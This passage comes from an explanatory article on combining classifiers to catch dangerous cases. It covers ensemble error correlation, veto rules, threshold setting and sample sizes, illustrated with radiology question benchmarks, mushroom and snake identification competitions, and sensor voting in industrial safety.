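| Mid-sized models from three companies | 5.0%, 6.5%, 8.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| High-capacity models from three companies | 5.5%, 7.5%, 9.0% | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| Three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen | 8.0%, 9.0%, 13.5% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| Small, medium and large models from three companies | 7.5%, 8.0%, 14.0% | 9.5% | 4.5% |

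Only the first ensemble made fewer high-risk errors than its best member. DeepSeek-R1, the best member of the second ensemble, was right 88.4% of the time on its own and made high-risk errors on 5.5% of questions. Combining its votes with those of two weaker models reduced accuracy to 85.5% and raised high-risk errors to 7.5%.

Wind and colleagues tested each ensemble under three conditions, which gives 12 comparisons. On average, the members made high-risk errors on 5.9% of questions, the votes on 5.2% and the best members on 4.4%. Voting therefore did better than choosing a model at random but worse than choosing the best one. The comparison slightly disadvantages voting because the researchers identified the best member after seeing the results, and separately for each measure, whereas a hospital would have to choose in advance. The differences are also small, since one question is worth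 half a percentage point.

The votes looked even worse on dangerous overconfidence, averaging 1.7 points above the best member, but this is partly due to how the study measured confidence. For each member, it took the share of repeated answers that matched the member's most common answer, then averaged these shares to get the ensemble's confidence. This measure is looser than the one used for single models. A model that gives the same answer 16 times out of 20 has a share of 0.80, but on the stricter scale its confidence is at most 0.69 for a question with four options. A member that confidently votes for a different option also raises the ensemble's confidence, although its disagreement should lower it.

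Synchronized failures occurred on 5.9% of questions on average in the closed-book condition, and on 6.5% with standard retrieval. The models' errors were far from independent. In the second ensemble, the members were wrong on 20%, 17% and 12% of the questions, and all three chose the same wrong option on 7.0%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong together on about 0.4% of questions, and would have chosen the same wrong option even less often.

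In a synchronized failure, each member of an ensemble gives the same wrong answer it would have given on its own, so it is a little misleading for Wind and colleagues to call this a new failure mode that ensembles introduce. The ensemble adds a unanimous vote, which a doctor could easily mistake for three independent opinions. A system that abstains when its members disagree would also let these answers through.

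They also infer that many of the ensembles' high-risk errors were unanimous, because synchronized failures and high-risk errors occurred at similar rates. This doesn't follow from the rates alone, since synchronized failures include clinically harmless wrong answers. With standard retrieval, the second ensemble had synchronized failures on 9.0% of questions but high-risk errors on only 5.0%, so on at least 4% of questions its synchronized failures were not high-risk.

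Asking one model repeatedly and taking its most common answer helped little. Across eight models in the closed-book condition, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.0% and high-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1%.

The study's main limitation is its labels. A second radiologist, who didn't know the original labels, agreed with the first on whether an option was high-risk in only 59.8% of cases. The second radiologist marked 69% of the options as high-risk, compared with 33% for the first. He agreed on 269 of the 289 options that the first had marked, so the two mostly differed on borderline cases. Still, the absolute rates depend heavily on who assigned the labels. The study also used only text questions with a fixed list of answers, while radiologists work with images and write free-text reports. Wind and colleagues warn against applying the rates to that work.

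### Testing a member on the wrong inputs

A model's miss rate is an average over the dangerous inputs in its test, and a system may give it a very different mix. Suppose a model misses 1% of easy dangers and 41% of hard ones. If 90% of the dangers in its test are easy, its miss rate is 5%. If the same model were second in a cascade, and the first model passed on only the hard inputs, it would miss 41% of the dangers it received.

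The selection can also help a model, as it does for specialist C when a good router sends it most of the rare dangers. A developer who saw only that C misses 40% of all dangers would probably discard it, even though it is the only model that reliably detects the rare ones.

### Setting each threshold separately

Tuning thresholds separately can cause a similar problem. Suppose one model flags suspicious scans and a second checks the flagged scans and dismisses false alarms. The developers set each model's threshold so that it misses at most 5% of dangers when tested alone. The pair misses a danger if either model does, so its miss rate can be as high as 10%. With three such stages it can reach 15%.

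When one warning is enough, thresholds that are best for each member can be far too cautious for the pair. Suppose two equally good members can each use a low threshold, with 5% misses and 20% false alarms, or a high one, with 15% misses and 4% false alarms. Out of 10,000 inputs, 200 are dangerous. A miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1. If the members' errors are independent, the results are:

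| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member, low threshold | 10 | 1,960 | 2,960 |
| One member, high threshold | 30 | 392 | 3,392 |
| Both members, low thresholds | 0.5 | 3,528 | 3,578 |
| Both members, high thresholds | 4.5 | 768 | 1,218 |

Two teams tuning their models separately would both choose the low threshold. The resulting system would cost more than either model alone, and almost three times as much as the pair with high thresholds.

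But the high thresholds are better only because the two models make different errors. If they always made the same errors, the pair would behave like a single model, and the low threshold would be best. The right threshold for each model therefore depends on how its errors overlap with the other's, which testing each model separately can't measure.

### Upgrades that make the system worse

Replacing a model with a better one can harm the system. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls this a self-defeating improvement. One model improves on its own test, but another model that uses its output gets worse, even after retraining.

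They demonstrated it with a system that detects cars and pedestrians using two cameras side by side. The first model estimates how far each point shifts between the two images. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so the system can convert the shifts into distances. Two other models use these distances to find cars and pedestrians. The researchers trained a new version of the first model, which lowered its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the detectors and measured their average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct.

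| Detector | With the old first model | With the improved first model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, first design | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, second design | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, first design | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, second design | 43.02 | 43.10 |

The new model was more accurate for objects within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, and most cars were relatively far away. Its test score improved because the test gave more weight to errors that had less effect on the car detectors.

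The pedestrian result is more surprising, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model was better. Wu and colleagues traced the problem to training the detectors on distant pedestrians as well, whose outlines had become noisier. When the detectors were trained only on nearby pedestrians, switching to the new model raised the score from 30.53 to 34.20 for the first design and from 44.10 to 46.14 for the second. This solved the problem for the second design, but the first still did no better than the 34.42 that the original system had scored with the old model.

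Wu and colleagues also describe two ways an upgrade can fail when a third model combines the outputs of two others. The two original models' errors may have cancelled out, so correcting one model's errors exposes the other's. Or the upgraded model may become a copy of the other, which removes information that only the old version provided.

The second problem is easy to reproduce in the invented example. Specialist C misses 80 of the 200 dangers, and a generalist like A misses only 45. Replacing C with a third generalist therefore looks like a large improvement:

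| Third member | Its own misses | Majority vote misses | Misses if one warning is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist C | 80 | 35.4 | 2.6 |
| New generalist, independent errors | 45 | 36.6 | 11.0 |
| New generalist, same errors as A | 45 | 45 | 19.5 |

The new member misses far fewer dangers than C, but the system misses more under both rules. When one warning is enough, the system misses at least four times as many as before, because no member now detects the rare danger well.

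An upgraded model can also miss dangers that the old version caught, even when its average performance improves. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for an input that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Suppose an old model catches 180 of 200 dangers and a new one catches 184. The new model may have caught the same 180 plus 4 others, or it may have caught 14 that the old model missed and missed 10 that the old model caught. In the second case, users who had learned to trust the model on those 10 would have no warning that it now misses them.

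*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that negative flips are common in language models after even slight changes to training. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) reports that earlier work found significant numbers of them between models that differed only in their random starting points.

*Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern in systems made of several modules. Replacing a module with another version improved some combinations and worsened others by similar amounts. The average change was close to zero, so a developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that the swap had no effect.

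### Testing the whole system

The remedy is to test the members together, on the same dangerous inputs and in the arrangement that people will use. In practice, this involves several steps:

1. Collect dangerous inputs of every known kind, in the form in which the system will receive them. A mushroom app needs photographs from ordinary phones, including poor ones.
2. Run every member on every input, even those that the router would send elsewhere, and save all the scores.
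3. Run the complete system with its actual thresholds. If it abstains, follow the input until a person reaches a verdict.
4. Count the system's misses separately for each kind of danger.
5. Repeat the test after any change to a member, a threshold, the combination rule or the source of the inputs.

The saved scores make it possible to build joint error tables. This one covers generalist A and specialist C on the 200 dangers of the invented example:

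| | C catches the danger | C misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A catches the danger | 85.5 | 69.5 |
| A misses it | 34.5 | 10.5 |

The double-fault rate is the bottom right cell divided by the total. *Data-Driven Logistic Regression Ensembles With Applications in Genomics* (2021) credits this measure to Giacinto and Roli. The rate is 10.5 out of 200, or about 5%, for A and C, and 19.5 out of 200, or nearly 10%, for generalists A and B. So if one warning is enough, A and C together miss about half as many dangers as A and B, even though C has the highest miss rate of the three.

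A simple disagreement rate is less useful for safety because two pairs of models can disagree equally often while one pair misses far more dangers together. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* explains that the share of inputs on which at least one of two models is wrong equals their disagreement rate plus their double-fault rate, which is the share on which both are wrong. As with correlations, developers should calculate the double-fault rate on dangerous inputs alone.

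With three or more members, the double-fault rates of all the pairs are not enough to determine how many dangers the system misses. Suppose each of three members misses 5% of dangers and every pair shares half of its misses, so that all three double-fault rates are 2.5%. If each pair shares different misses, a majority vote misses 7.5% of dangers, while a rule that needs just one warning misses none. If all three members share the same misses, both rules miss 2.5%. To tell these cases apart, developers need to count the dangers missed by exactly one member, by exactly two and by all three. For equally weighted votes, these counts give the miss rate under any rule that requires a set number of warnings.

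Counting errors separately for each kind of danger keeps a common kind from hiding a rare one. On RadSaFE-200, the average closed-book rate of high-risk errors was 12.0%, but it ranged from 3.6% on questions about the urinary and reproductive organs to 31.3% on nuclear medicine. The nuclear medicine rate comes from only 11 questions, so it is a rough estimate and a reason to collect more questions on that subject.

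Retesting after changes also seems worthwhile, although the evidence is limited. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested a staged upgrade process for embodied agents such as robots, with compatibility checks, sandbox trials, a period in which the new version ran without controlling anything, and a way to return to the old version. The process prevented all unsafe activations. Without it, every faulty upgrade went into use, and by the fourth round all activations were unsafe. Success on ordinary tasks was similar with and without the process, at 65 to 73%, so it did not reveal the problem. However, the researchers planted faults of the kinds their checks looked for, so the result probably overstates how well the process would handle unexpected faults.

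### How many dangerous cases are enough?

A test in which the system misses nothing doesn't prove that it never misses. If the true miss rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no misses in *n* independent dangerous cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

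If a model misses none of 100 dangerous cases, its true miss rate could still be about 3%. This estimate uses the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for drug trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody suffered a particular side effect. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%, developers need about 300 dangerous cases with no misses, or about 475 with one miss.

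For other confidence levels, only the numerator changes, to about 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%.

Only dangerous cases count towards *n*. If 2% of inputs are dangerous, a random sample needs about 15,000 inputs to include 300 dangers. The rule also applies separately to each subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for side effects by age and gender. If a system caught all 200 dangers in the invented example, the limit on its miss rate would be 1.5% overall but 6% for the 50 rare ones. Showing that it misses at most 1% of the rare kind would take 300 rare dangers, or about 60,000 random inputs.

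A model could choose no high-risk options on RadSaFE-200 and still have a true high-risk error rate of about 2% on similar questions, because only 138 of the test's questions have such an option.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the system will face. Three hundred photographs of 30 death caps provide much less evidence than one photograph each of 300 death caps. The limit also no longer holds if developers adjust the thresholds on the test cases and then reuse those cases for the test.

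Multiplying the members' miss rates avoids a large, expensive test of the whole system, but it assumes that their errors are independent. If two members each miss 5% of dangers and a warning from either is enough, multiplying gives a miss rate of 0.25%. Checking that rate directly would take about 1,200 dangerous cases without a miss.

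## How does a veto on dangerous classes work, and what does it cost?

Several examples in the previous section used the simplest veto rule, in which one member's warning is enough to label an input dangerous. This rule causes additional false alarms, and whether they are worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

### How likely must a danger be to justify a warning?

Suppose a system puts the probability that an input is dangerous at *p*, and that this probability is well calibrated. A miss costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$. If the system answers "harmless", the expected cost is $pC_m$. If it warns, the expected cost is $(1-p)C_f$. Warning is therefore cheaper when

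$$(1-p)\,C_f < p\,C_m \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general version that also allows for the costs of correct decisions. He pointed out that it can be rational to act on the less likely class, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Likewise, nobody should eat a mushroom with a 5% chance of being a death cap, even though it is probably something else.

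In the invented example, 2% of inputs are dangerous, which is above the threshold of 1/101. Without a classifier, labelling all 10,000 inputs dangerous would cost 9,800, while labelling them all harmless would cost 20,000. At these costs, classifiers are useful mainly for finding inputs safe enough to clear. Each "harmless" verdict needs evidence that lowers the probability of danger from 2% to below 1%.

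This makes the cost rule hard to apply directly. A probability of 2% instead of 0.5% changes the verdict, and developers need a lot of data to check calibration at such low values. Combining several members' scores into one calibrated probability is also difficult. A veto avoids combining the scores, because developers only have to decide which signs of danger are strong enough to trigger it on their own.

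### Which members can veto, and on what evidence?

Under a hard veto, an ordinary warning from any member blocks the verdict "harmless". If all members use the same threshold, this is the same as comparing the highest danger score with that threshold. Low scores have no effect, so a mistaken score of 0.02 can't override a correct 0.95, whereas it could under the most-confident-member rule.

A thresholded veto requires stronger evidence than a hard veto. Suppose a system averages three danger scores and warns if the average is at least 0.5, but also warns if any single score reaches 0.9. The poisonous mushroom with scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.95 had an average of 0.483, so averaging alone would have cleared it, but the 0.95 triggers a warning. A lone score of 0.60 would count only towards the average. This rule raises fewer false alarms than a hard veto, but it can miss a danger that one member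 detects with moderate confidence. It also needs a separate threshold for each member if their scores aren't comparable, since a model whose scores never exceed 0.7 could never trigger a veto set at 0.9.

A designer can also reserve the veto for one trusted specialist model. In a mushroom app, a model trained on the genus *Amanita* could block the verdict "edible" alone, while the other models' outputs would be combined by majority vote. False alarms would then come only from the specialist or the vote. The specialist needs a good record of detecting the danger it covers, and its veto adds little protection against other dangers.

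### The veto in the invented example

In the invented example, generalists A and B are good at detecting the common danger and specialist C is good at detecting the rare one. If any member can veto, the system misses a danger only when all three members miss it. If their errors are independent, the system misses on average 150 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the common dangers and 50 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 1.8 of the rare ones. It clears a harmless input only if no member flags it, which happens 0.95³ = 85.7% of the time. The other 14.3% of the 9,800 harmless inputs cause false alarms.

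The table compares this with a majority vote, and with a vote that C alone can override by raising a warning. The costs are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Warnings that are real | Cost at 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 35.4 | 71 | 70% | 3,611 |
| Majority vote, with a veto for C | 18.5 | 513 | 26% | 2,358 |
| Veto for every member | 2.6 | 1,398 | 12% | 1,653 |

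The full veto catches more than 90% of the dangerous cases that the vote misses and has the lowest cost, but only about one in eight of its warnings is correct.

Applying the cost rule to each pattern of warnings shows when each rule is best. The majority vote clears every input that only one member flags, so the question is how many of those inputs are dangerous:

| Members that flag the input | Dangerous inputs | Harmless inputs | Harmless inputs for each dangerous one |
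|---|---|---|---|
| Only C | 17.0 | 442 | 26 |
| Only A (the same for only B) | 8.0 | 442 | 56 |
| None | 2.6 | 8,402 | about 3,300 |

Acting on warnings that only C raises produces 26 false alarms for each danger caught, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than 26 times as bad as a false alarm. For warnings that only A or only B raises, the ratio must be above 56. Only C should therefore have a veto when the ratio is between 26 and 56. At a ratio of 100, every member should have one. Above about 3,300, the system shouldn't clear any input, because even one that no member flags is too risky.

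These figures hold only if the members err independently. Suppose instead that all three miss the same 5% of dangers, perhaps because the photograph doesn't show the deciding feature, and do as well as before on the rest. The system then misses those 10 dangers plus 95% of the original 2.55, or about 12.4, which is nearly five times as many misses with the same number of false alarms. Testing A alone would show a much smaller increase, from 45 misses to about 53.

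The veto would still be better than the vote, whose misses would rise to about 44. But the veto's "harmless" verdicts would be much less reliable: one in 680 would be false, instead of one in 3,300.

A veto causes fewer false alarms when its members' false alarms overlap. If all three members raised false alarms on the same 490 harmless inputs, the full veto would cause 490 false alarms instead of 1,398. The best members for a veto therefore miss different dangers but raise false alarms on the same harmless inputs.

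### One-out-of-two and two-out-of-three voting

Engineers in functional safety, which covers automatic protection in places such as chemical plants, have long used similar rules. A plant might have several pressure sensors that can trigger a shutdown. If a sensor doesn't trigger one when the pressure is dangerous, engineers call it a dangerous failure, which corresponds to a miss. If it shuts the plant down for no reason, they call it a safe failure or a spurious trip, which corresponds to a false alarm.

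In one-out-of-two voting, either of two devices can trigger the shutdown (Kenexis, *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting*, 2018), so it is a hard veto with two members. According to Instrumentation Tools' *1oo2 Voting Architecture*, this setup makes a dangerous failure less than a tenth as likely as with one device but doubles the rate of spurious trips.

Two-out-of-three voting, a majority vote, can tolerate one failure of either type, according to Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture*. The trade magazine PTQ (2024) reports that it improves on a single device for both types, but is no better than one-out-of-two voting at preventing dangerous failures.

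Calculations of this kind have to include common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several devices. A blocked pipe that feeds two pressure sensors would be an example. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling them to an American study of reactor safety in 1975. In the beta-factor model, a fraction $\beta$ of each device's failures affects all the devices together. The safety consultancy exida gives a simplified formula for the average probability that a one-out-of-two system fails when needed:

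$$\frac{(\lambda_N T)^2}{3} + \frac{\lambda_C T}{2}$$

Here *T* is the time between tests, $\lambda_N$ is the rate of dangerous failures that affect one device, and $\lambda_C$ is the rate of those that affect both. If $\lambda$ is a device's total rate of dangerous failures, then $\lambda_N=(1-\beta)\lambda$ and $\lambda_C=\beta\lambda$. For two-out-of-three voting, the first term is three times as large, because any of three pairs of devices could fail.

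Kenexis uses a baseline of 3.3% for a single device. Putting that into the formula gives:

| Arrangement | Fails when needed, no common causes | Fails when needed, $\beta$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| One out of two | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| Two out of three | 0.44% | 0.56% |

A common cause behind only one failure in 20 doubles the failure probability of the one-out-of-two system. Adding more devices could never reduce that probability below 5% of a single device's, because the second term alone contributes that much. In the invented example, 5% of all dangers defeat every member, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 20% for generalist A.

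exida also discusses a case in which common causes help. If a system needs all four of its devices to work, a higher $\beta$ makes failure less likely, because failures that coincide spoil fewer occasions than failures that happen separately. A classifier system that warned only when every member did would benefit from shared misses in the same way.

The comparison with sensors has two limits. Engineers usually combine similar devices that can all detect the same hazard, so two-out-of-three voting works well. In the invented example, C is the only member that reliably detects rare dangers, so a majority vote misses 20.4 of the 50. A technician can find and replace a broken sensor at the next test, but a model that misses a type of mushroom will keep missing it until someone retrains the model or changes the threshold.

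### A veto in the FungiCLEF 2024 competition

FungiCLEF is an annual competition in identifying fungi from photographs. Its 2024 edition set an explicit penalty for missing a poisonous species, and the winning team used a form of veto. The models are now two years old, but the published results clearly show the veto's benefits and drawbacks.

Picek, Šulc and Matas, in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024*, describe the rules. The training data consisted of 295,938 photographs of 1,604 species, all from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, to which members of the public submit their finds. The test covered 1,398 species, of which 649 did not appear in the training data. For those, the correct answer was "unknown". The organisers calculated two scores and ranked the seven teams by their sum, so lower was better:

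- The classification error was the share of observations with the wrong species name.
- The poison-confusion loss was an average cost per observation. A poisonous species labelled edible cost 100, an edible species labelled poisonous cost 1, and any other answer cost nothing.

The winners were Wolf, Thelen and Beyerer, in *Poison-Aware Open-Set Fungi Classification*. Their model gives each species a confidence, and the rule then finds the poisonous species with the highest confidence. It promotes that species to first place if

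$$p_{\text{poisonous}} > \frac{p_{\text{top}}}{\alpha}$$

where $p_{\text{top}}$ is the highest confidence overall and $\alpha$ is a factor that the designer chooses. Suppose the model gives an edible species 0.60 and a poisonous one 0.07. With a factor of 10, the poisonous species needs more than 0.06, so the rule promotes it. With a factor of 5, it would need more than 0.12, and the edible species would stay in first place.

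Wolf and colleagues compared several factors on the validation data:

| Factor $\alpha$ | Classification error | Poison-confusion loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promotion | 0.410 | 0.181 | 0.591 |
| 2 | 0.411 | 0.144 | 0.555 |
| 5 | 0.413 | 0.106 | 0.518 |
| 10 | 0.416 | 0.076 | 0.492 |
| 20 | 0.421 | 0.079 | 0.500 |

A factor of 10 cut the poison-confusion loss by 0.105, which was more than half. The loss counts each miss as 100, so the model labelled at least ten fewer poisonous mushrooms as edible per 10,000 observations, but it gave the wrong species name about 60 more times.

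A factor of 20 did worse on both scores. Raising the factor can only promote more poisonous species, so it can't have caused more misses. The increase from 0.076 to 0.079 must therefore come from false alarms, roughly 30 or more extra per 10,000 observations.

It is slightly surprising that the best factor was so low. If only one edible and one poisonous species were plausible, the promotion rule would warn when the probability of the poisonous one exceeded $1/(1+\alpha)$. A factor of 100 would then match the cost rule's threshold of 1/101, while a factor of 10 gives 1/11. The best factor was probably low because the scores weren't calibrated. Wolf and colleagues trained the model with label smoothing, which assigns some of the target probability to wrong species, so a small score for a poisonous species may be weak evidence of danger. Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment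 when a model's scores rank inputs well but aren't accurate probabilities, and the team chose the factor this way.

This veto uses only one model's output, so it can make the system act on the model's second- or third-ranked class but provides no independent check. If the model gives a death cap almost no probability, no reasonable factor will rank it first.

The veto lowered the poison-confusion loss but raised the classification error by adding false alarms. Two other changes lowered both. Training the model to predict the genus as well as the species lowered the loss from 0.220 to 0.181 and slightly reduced the classification error. Adding the date, location, habitat and the material the fungus was growing on lowered the loss from 0.068 to 0.051 and the classification error from 0.378 to 0.329.

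### The more accurate ensemble that came second

The runner-up was an ensemble. Etheredge, in *OpenWGAN-GP for Fine-Grained Open-Set Fungi Classification*, averaged the probabilities of three image models, two of which also used information such as date and habitat. Wolf and colleagues list these scores for the top three entries on the private part of the test data, which the teams could not see until the competition ended:

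| Entry | Classification error | Poison-confusion loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues (one model with a veto) | 0.311 | 0.090 | 0.401 |
| Etheredge (average of three models) | 0.244 | 0.163 | 0.407 |
| Team "upupup" | 0.390 | 0.072 | 0.462 |

The ensemble named far more species correctly than the winner, but its poison-confusion loss was almost twice as high. In Etheredge's own tests, averaging did little to reduce this loss. His best ensemble had a classification error of 0.239, 14% lower than its best member's 0.280, but its poison-confusion loss was only about 4% lower, at 0.168 compared with 0.176. Averaging three copies of one design, trained on different portions of the data, reduced the classification error from 0.280 to 0.246 but left the poison-confusion loss at 0.176.

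Etheredge also used a training penalty for confusing edible and poisonous species. Removing it from one model raised the poison-confusion loss from 0.307 to 0.418. However, the published formula puts the weight of 100 on edible mushrooms, which penalises false alarms more heavily than misses. If the code did the same, reversing the weights might have lowered the ensemble's poison-confusion loss further.

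The sources disagree about how decisive the win was. The overview by Picek and colleagues gives the winner a final score of 0.362 on the private test data, while Wolf and colleagues give 0.401. The overview probably printed the public final scores under the wrong heading, because its "private" final scores match the public ones in Etheredge's paper for all six teams he lists, although the separate scores for classification and poison confusion don't match. Teams could see the public results during the competition, and Wolf and colleagues chose their final factor of 13 for its performance on the public data. On the private data, by their own account, they beat the ensemble by only 0.006.

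A veto could also be combined with an ensemble. Applying the promotion rule to Etheredge's averaged probabilities might have provided both the ensemble's accuracy and better protection against poisonous species, but neither paper reports testing this.

### When "unknown" counts as edible

FungiCLEF scored an answer of "unknown" as edible, so an entry received the full penalty of 100 if its model answered "unknown" for a death cap.

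Etheredge trained a separate detector for unknown species and measured what happened when it could override the ensemble:

| Use of the detector | Classification error | Poison-confusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.379 | 0.181 |
| Detector can override any answer | 0.229 | 0.444 |
| Detector can't override a poisonous species | 0.246 | 0.176 |

The detector greatly reduced the classification error. But when it could override any answer, it also more than doubled the poison-confusion loss, because it replaced correct warnings about poisonous species with "unknown". Etheredge fixed this with another veto, which made the system ignore the detector if the ensemble's first choice was poisonous. This kept most of the gain in accuracy and removed the extra danger.

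Wolf and colleagues used a softer version of the veto. Their model returned "unknown" when the entropy of its prediction, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread across species, exceeded a limit. The limit was 2.5 if the most likely species was edible and 7 if it was poisonous, so replacing a poisonous prediction with "unknown" required much more uncertainty.

Whether "unknown" falsely reassures users depends on what the app displays. "Unknown species, do not eat" is a warning, but if the app shows only "unknown" beside a list of poisonous species that the mushroom apparently doesn't match, a forager could think the mushroom is safe. If users read "unknown" that way, it is reasonable to score it as "edible", because this discourages developers from using "unknown" to avoid identifying poisonous species.

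The scoring is harder to defend for species that really are missing from the training data. Wolf and colleagues report that the poison-confusion loss treats all of these as edible. If a model mistook an unfamiliar poisonous mushroom for a familiar poisonous one, the loss would count its warning as a false alarm, even though the warning could save someone's life. A better design would add a separate verdict, "cannot confirm that this is edible", which blocks the verdict "edible" without naming a species.

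The next edition of the competition dropped the poison cost from its ranking. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025* (Janouskova, Matas and Picek, 2025) describes a contest on rare species that counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere among five suggestions. This suits experts who want a shortlist, but a list of four edible species followed by the correct deadly one would get full marks. The related benchmark FungiTastic still offers a task with separate costs for the two errors, and its *Cost-sensitive Classification* page lets researchers define their own costs.

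### Snakes and chat models

The winner of SnakeCLEF 2023, a similar competition for snakes, also used a veto within one model. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Watch out Venomous Snake Species*, trained a model to recognise 1,784 species. If its confidence in the leading species was fairly low, the system classified the snake as venomous if any of the five most likely species was venomous. This raised the score on the public leaderboard from 91.98 to 93.65 out of 100.

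The score combined several types of error, so it doesn't show how many misses the veto removed. It also weighted mistaking a venomous snake for a harmless one only 2.5 times as heavily as the reverse, a much lower ratio than FungiCLEF's. The rule applies only when the model is uncertain, so it doesn't catch venomous snakes that the model confidently misclassifies, a weakness the mushroom version avoids. When the rule does apply, it sets no minimum confidence for the venomous species, so a very unlikely fifth choice can trigger a warning.

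Tests of chat models in 2026 show why a veto is still relevant for newer systems. When the company Quesma required models to answer with species names only, 46% of replies about the death cap identified it correctly and 17% named an edible species. For the deadly fool's funnel, a small white mushroom that grows in grass, 49% of replies named an edible species. These figures are averages across models, so we can't tell from them how many of the errors a veto would catch if any one model could trigger it by naming a poisonous species.

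One model, Muse Spark 1.2, appeared safe in this test only because it often gave no answer, like the snake app that returned no results.

Quesma then showed nine models 360 photographs of poisonous mushrooms and let them reply freely. Only one reply, from Gemini 3.8 Flash, named an edible species without any warning. It identified a brown roll-rim as a shiitake. The other replies that mistook a poisonous mushroom for an edible species included some caution. These warnings act somewhat like a veto on eating the mushroom, if the user heeds them.

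### Setting the threshold from dangerous cases

A designer can choose a veto threshold by its cost or by the miss rate it allows. In the first method, the designer uses labelled inputs to calculate the total cost of misses and false alarms at each possible threshold, then picks the threshold with the lowest total. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide for the programming library scikit-learn, demonstrates this with bank loans and notes that the default threshold of 0.5 is probably not the best.

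The labelled inputs usually contain a much higher share of dangers than the system will face, because developers collect rare cases on purpose. Elkan proved how to correct for this, provided that the dangerous and harmless inputs each look the same as in real use. The correction is easiest to apply to the odds, meaning the probability of danger divided by the probability of no danger. If half the labelled inputs are dangerous but only 2% are in real use, the odds in real use are 49 times lower. The cost rule's threshold of 1/101 corresponds to odds of 1 to 100, which become 49 to 100 on the labelled set, or a score of 0.33. Using a threshold of 0.01 on those scores would cause many unnecessary false alarms.

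Setting the threshold by miss rate needs no calibrated probabilities, only scores that tend to be higher for dangerous inputs. For a hard veto, it works like this:

1. Collect *n* dangerous cases that played no part in training or calibrating the members.
2. Run all the members that have a veto on each case, and record the highest danger score. If the members use different scales, convert their scores to a common one first, for instance by replacing each score with the share of harmless inputs that the same member scores lower.
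3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest.
4. Count the false alarms on a separate set of harmless inputs.

If a new danger comes from the same mix as the others, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the $n+1$ positions among the sorted scores. The system misses it if it falls below the *k*-th lowest, so the probability of a miss is

$$\frac{k}{n+1}$$

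assuming that no two scores are equal. With 300 dangerous cases and the threshold at the third-lowest score, this is 3/301, or about 1%.

That figure is an average over all the sets of cases the designer might have collected, and an unlucky set could give a higher miss rate. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 1%, the designer would have to use the lowest of the 300 scores, in line with the 3/*n* bound from the previous section. The bound allows for choosing the threshold in this way, but it would no longer hold if the designer also used the same cases to decide which members should have a veto.

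If the lowest danger score sets the threshold for the whole system, one blurred photograph with a score of 0.03 might cause false alarms on half the harmless inputs. The designer can check whether that photograph is mislabelled, or reject all photographs of such poor quality before they reach the classifiers. If the system also rejects them in real use, the remaining cases still represent the inputs it will classify. Deleting only that photograph would make the miss rate look lower than it is.

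Misses of rare dangers need to be counted separately. If 270 of the 300 cases are common dangers and 30 are rare, the three lowest scores could easily all belong to rare ones. With the threshold at the third-lowest score, the system would miss two of the 30 rare cases, or about 7%, while the overall miss rate of two in 300 still looked acceptable. Setting a threshold for each kind and using the lowest would limit misses of the rare kind but would cause more false alarms.

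### Do people ignore frequent warnings?

When every member has a veto, seven out of eight warnings in the invented example are false. People who learn this may start ignoring the warnings, which would then prevent no harm.

In the example, the full veto catches 197.5 dangers, 32.9 more than the majority vote. If people heeded every warning from the vote but ignored more than one in six from the veto, more dangers would get through under the veto. That margin is fairly small, given that only 12% of the veto's warnings are real, compared with 70% of the vote's.

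One response is to count lost attention as part of the harm of a false alarm. Suppose a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm does directly, but reduced attention to future warnings doubles the false alarm's total harm. The ratio then falls to 50 to 1, at which only specialist C should have a veto and about one warning in four is real. Warning fatigue is therefore a reason to limit which specialists can veto, but not necessarily to abandon vetoes. However, designers rarely know how much each false alarm reduces attention, and the effect may grow sharply once people decide that a system is unreliable.

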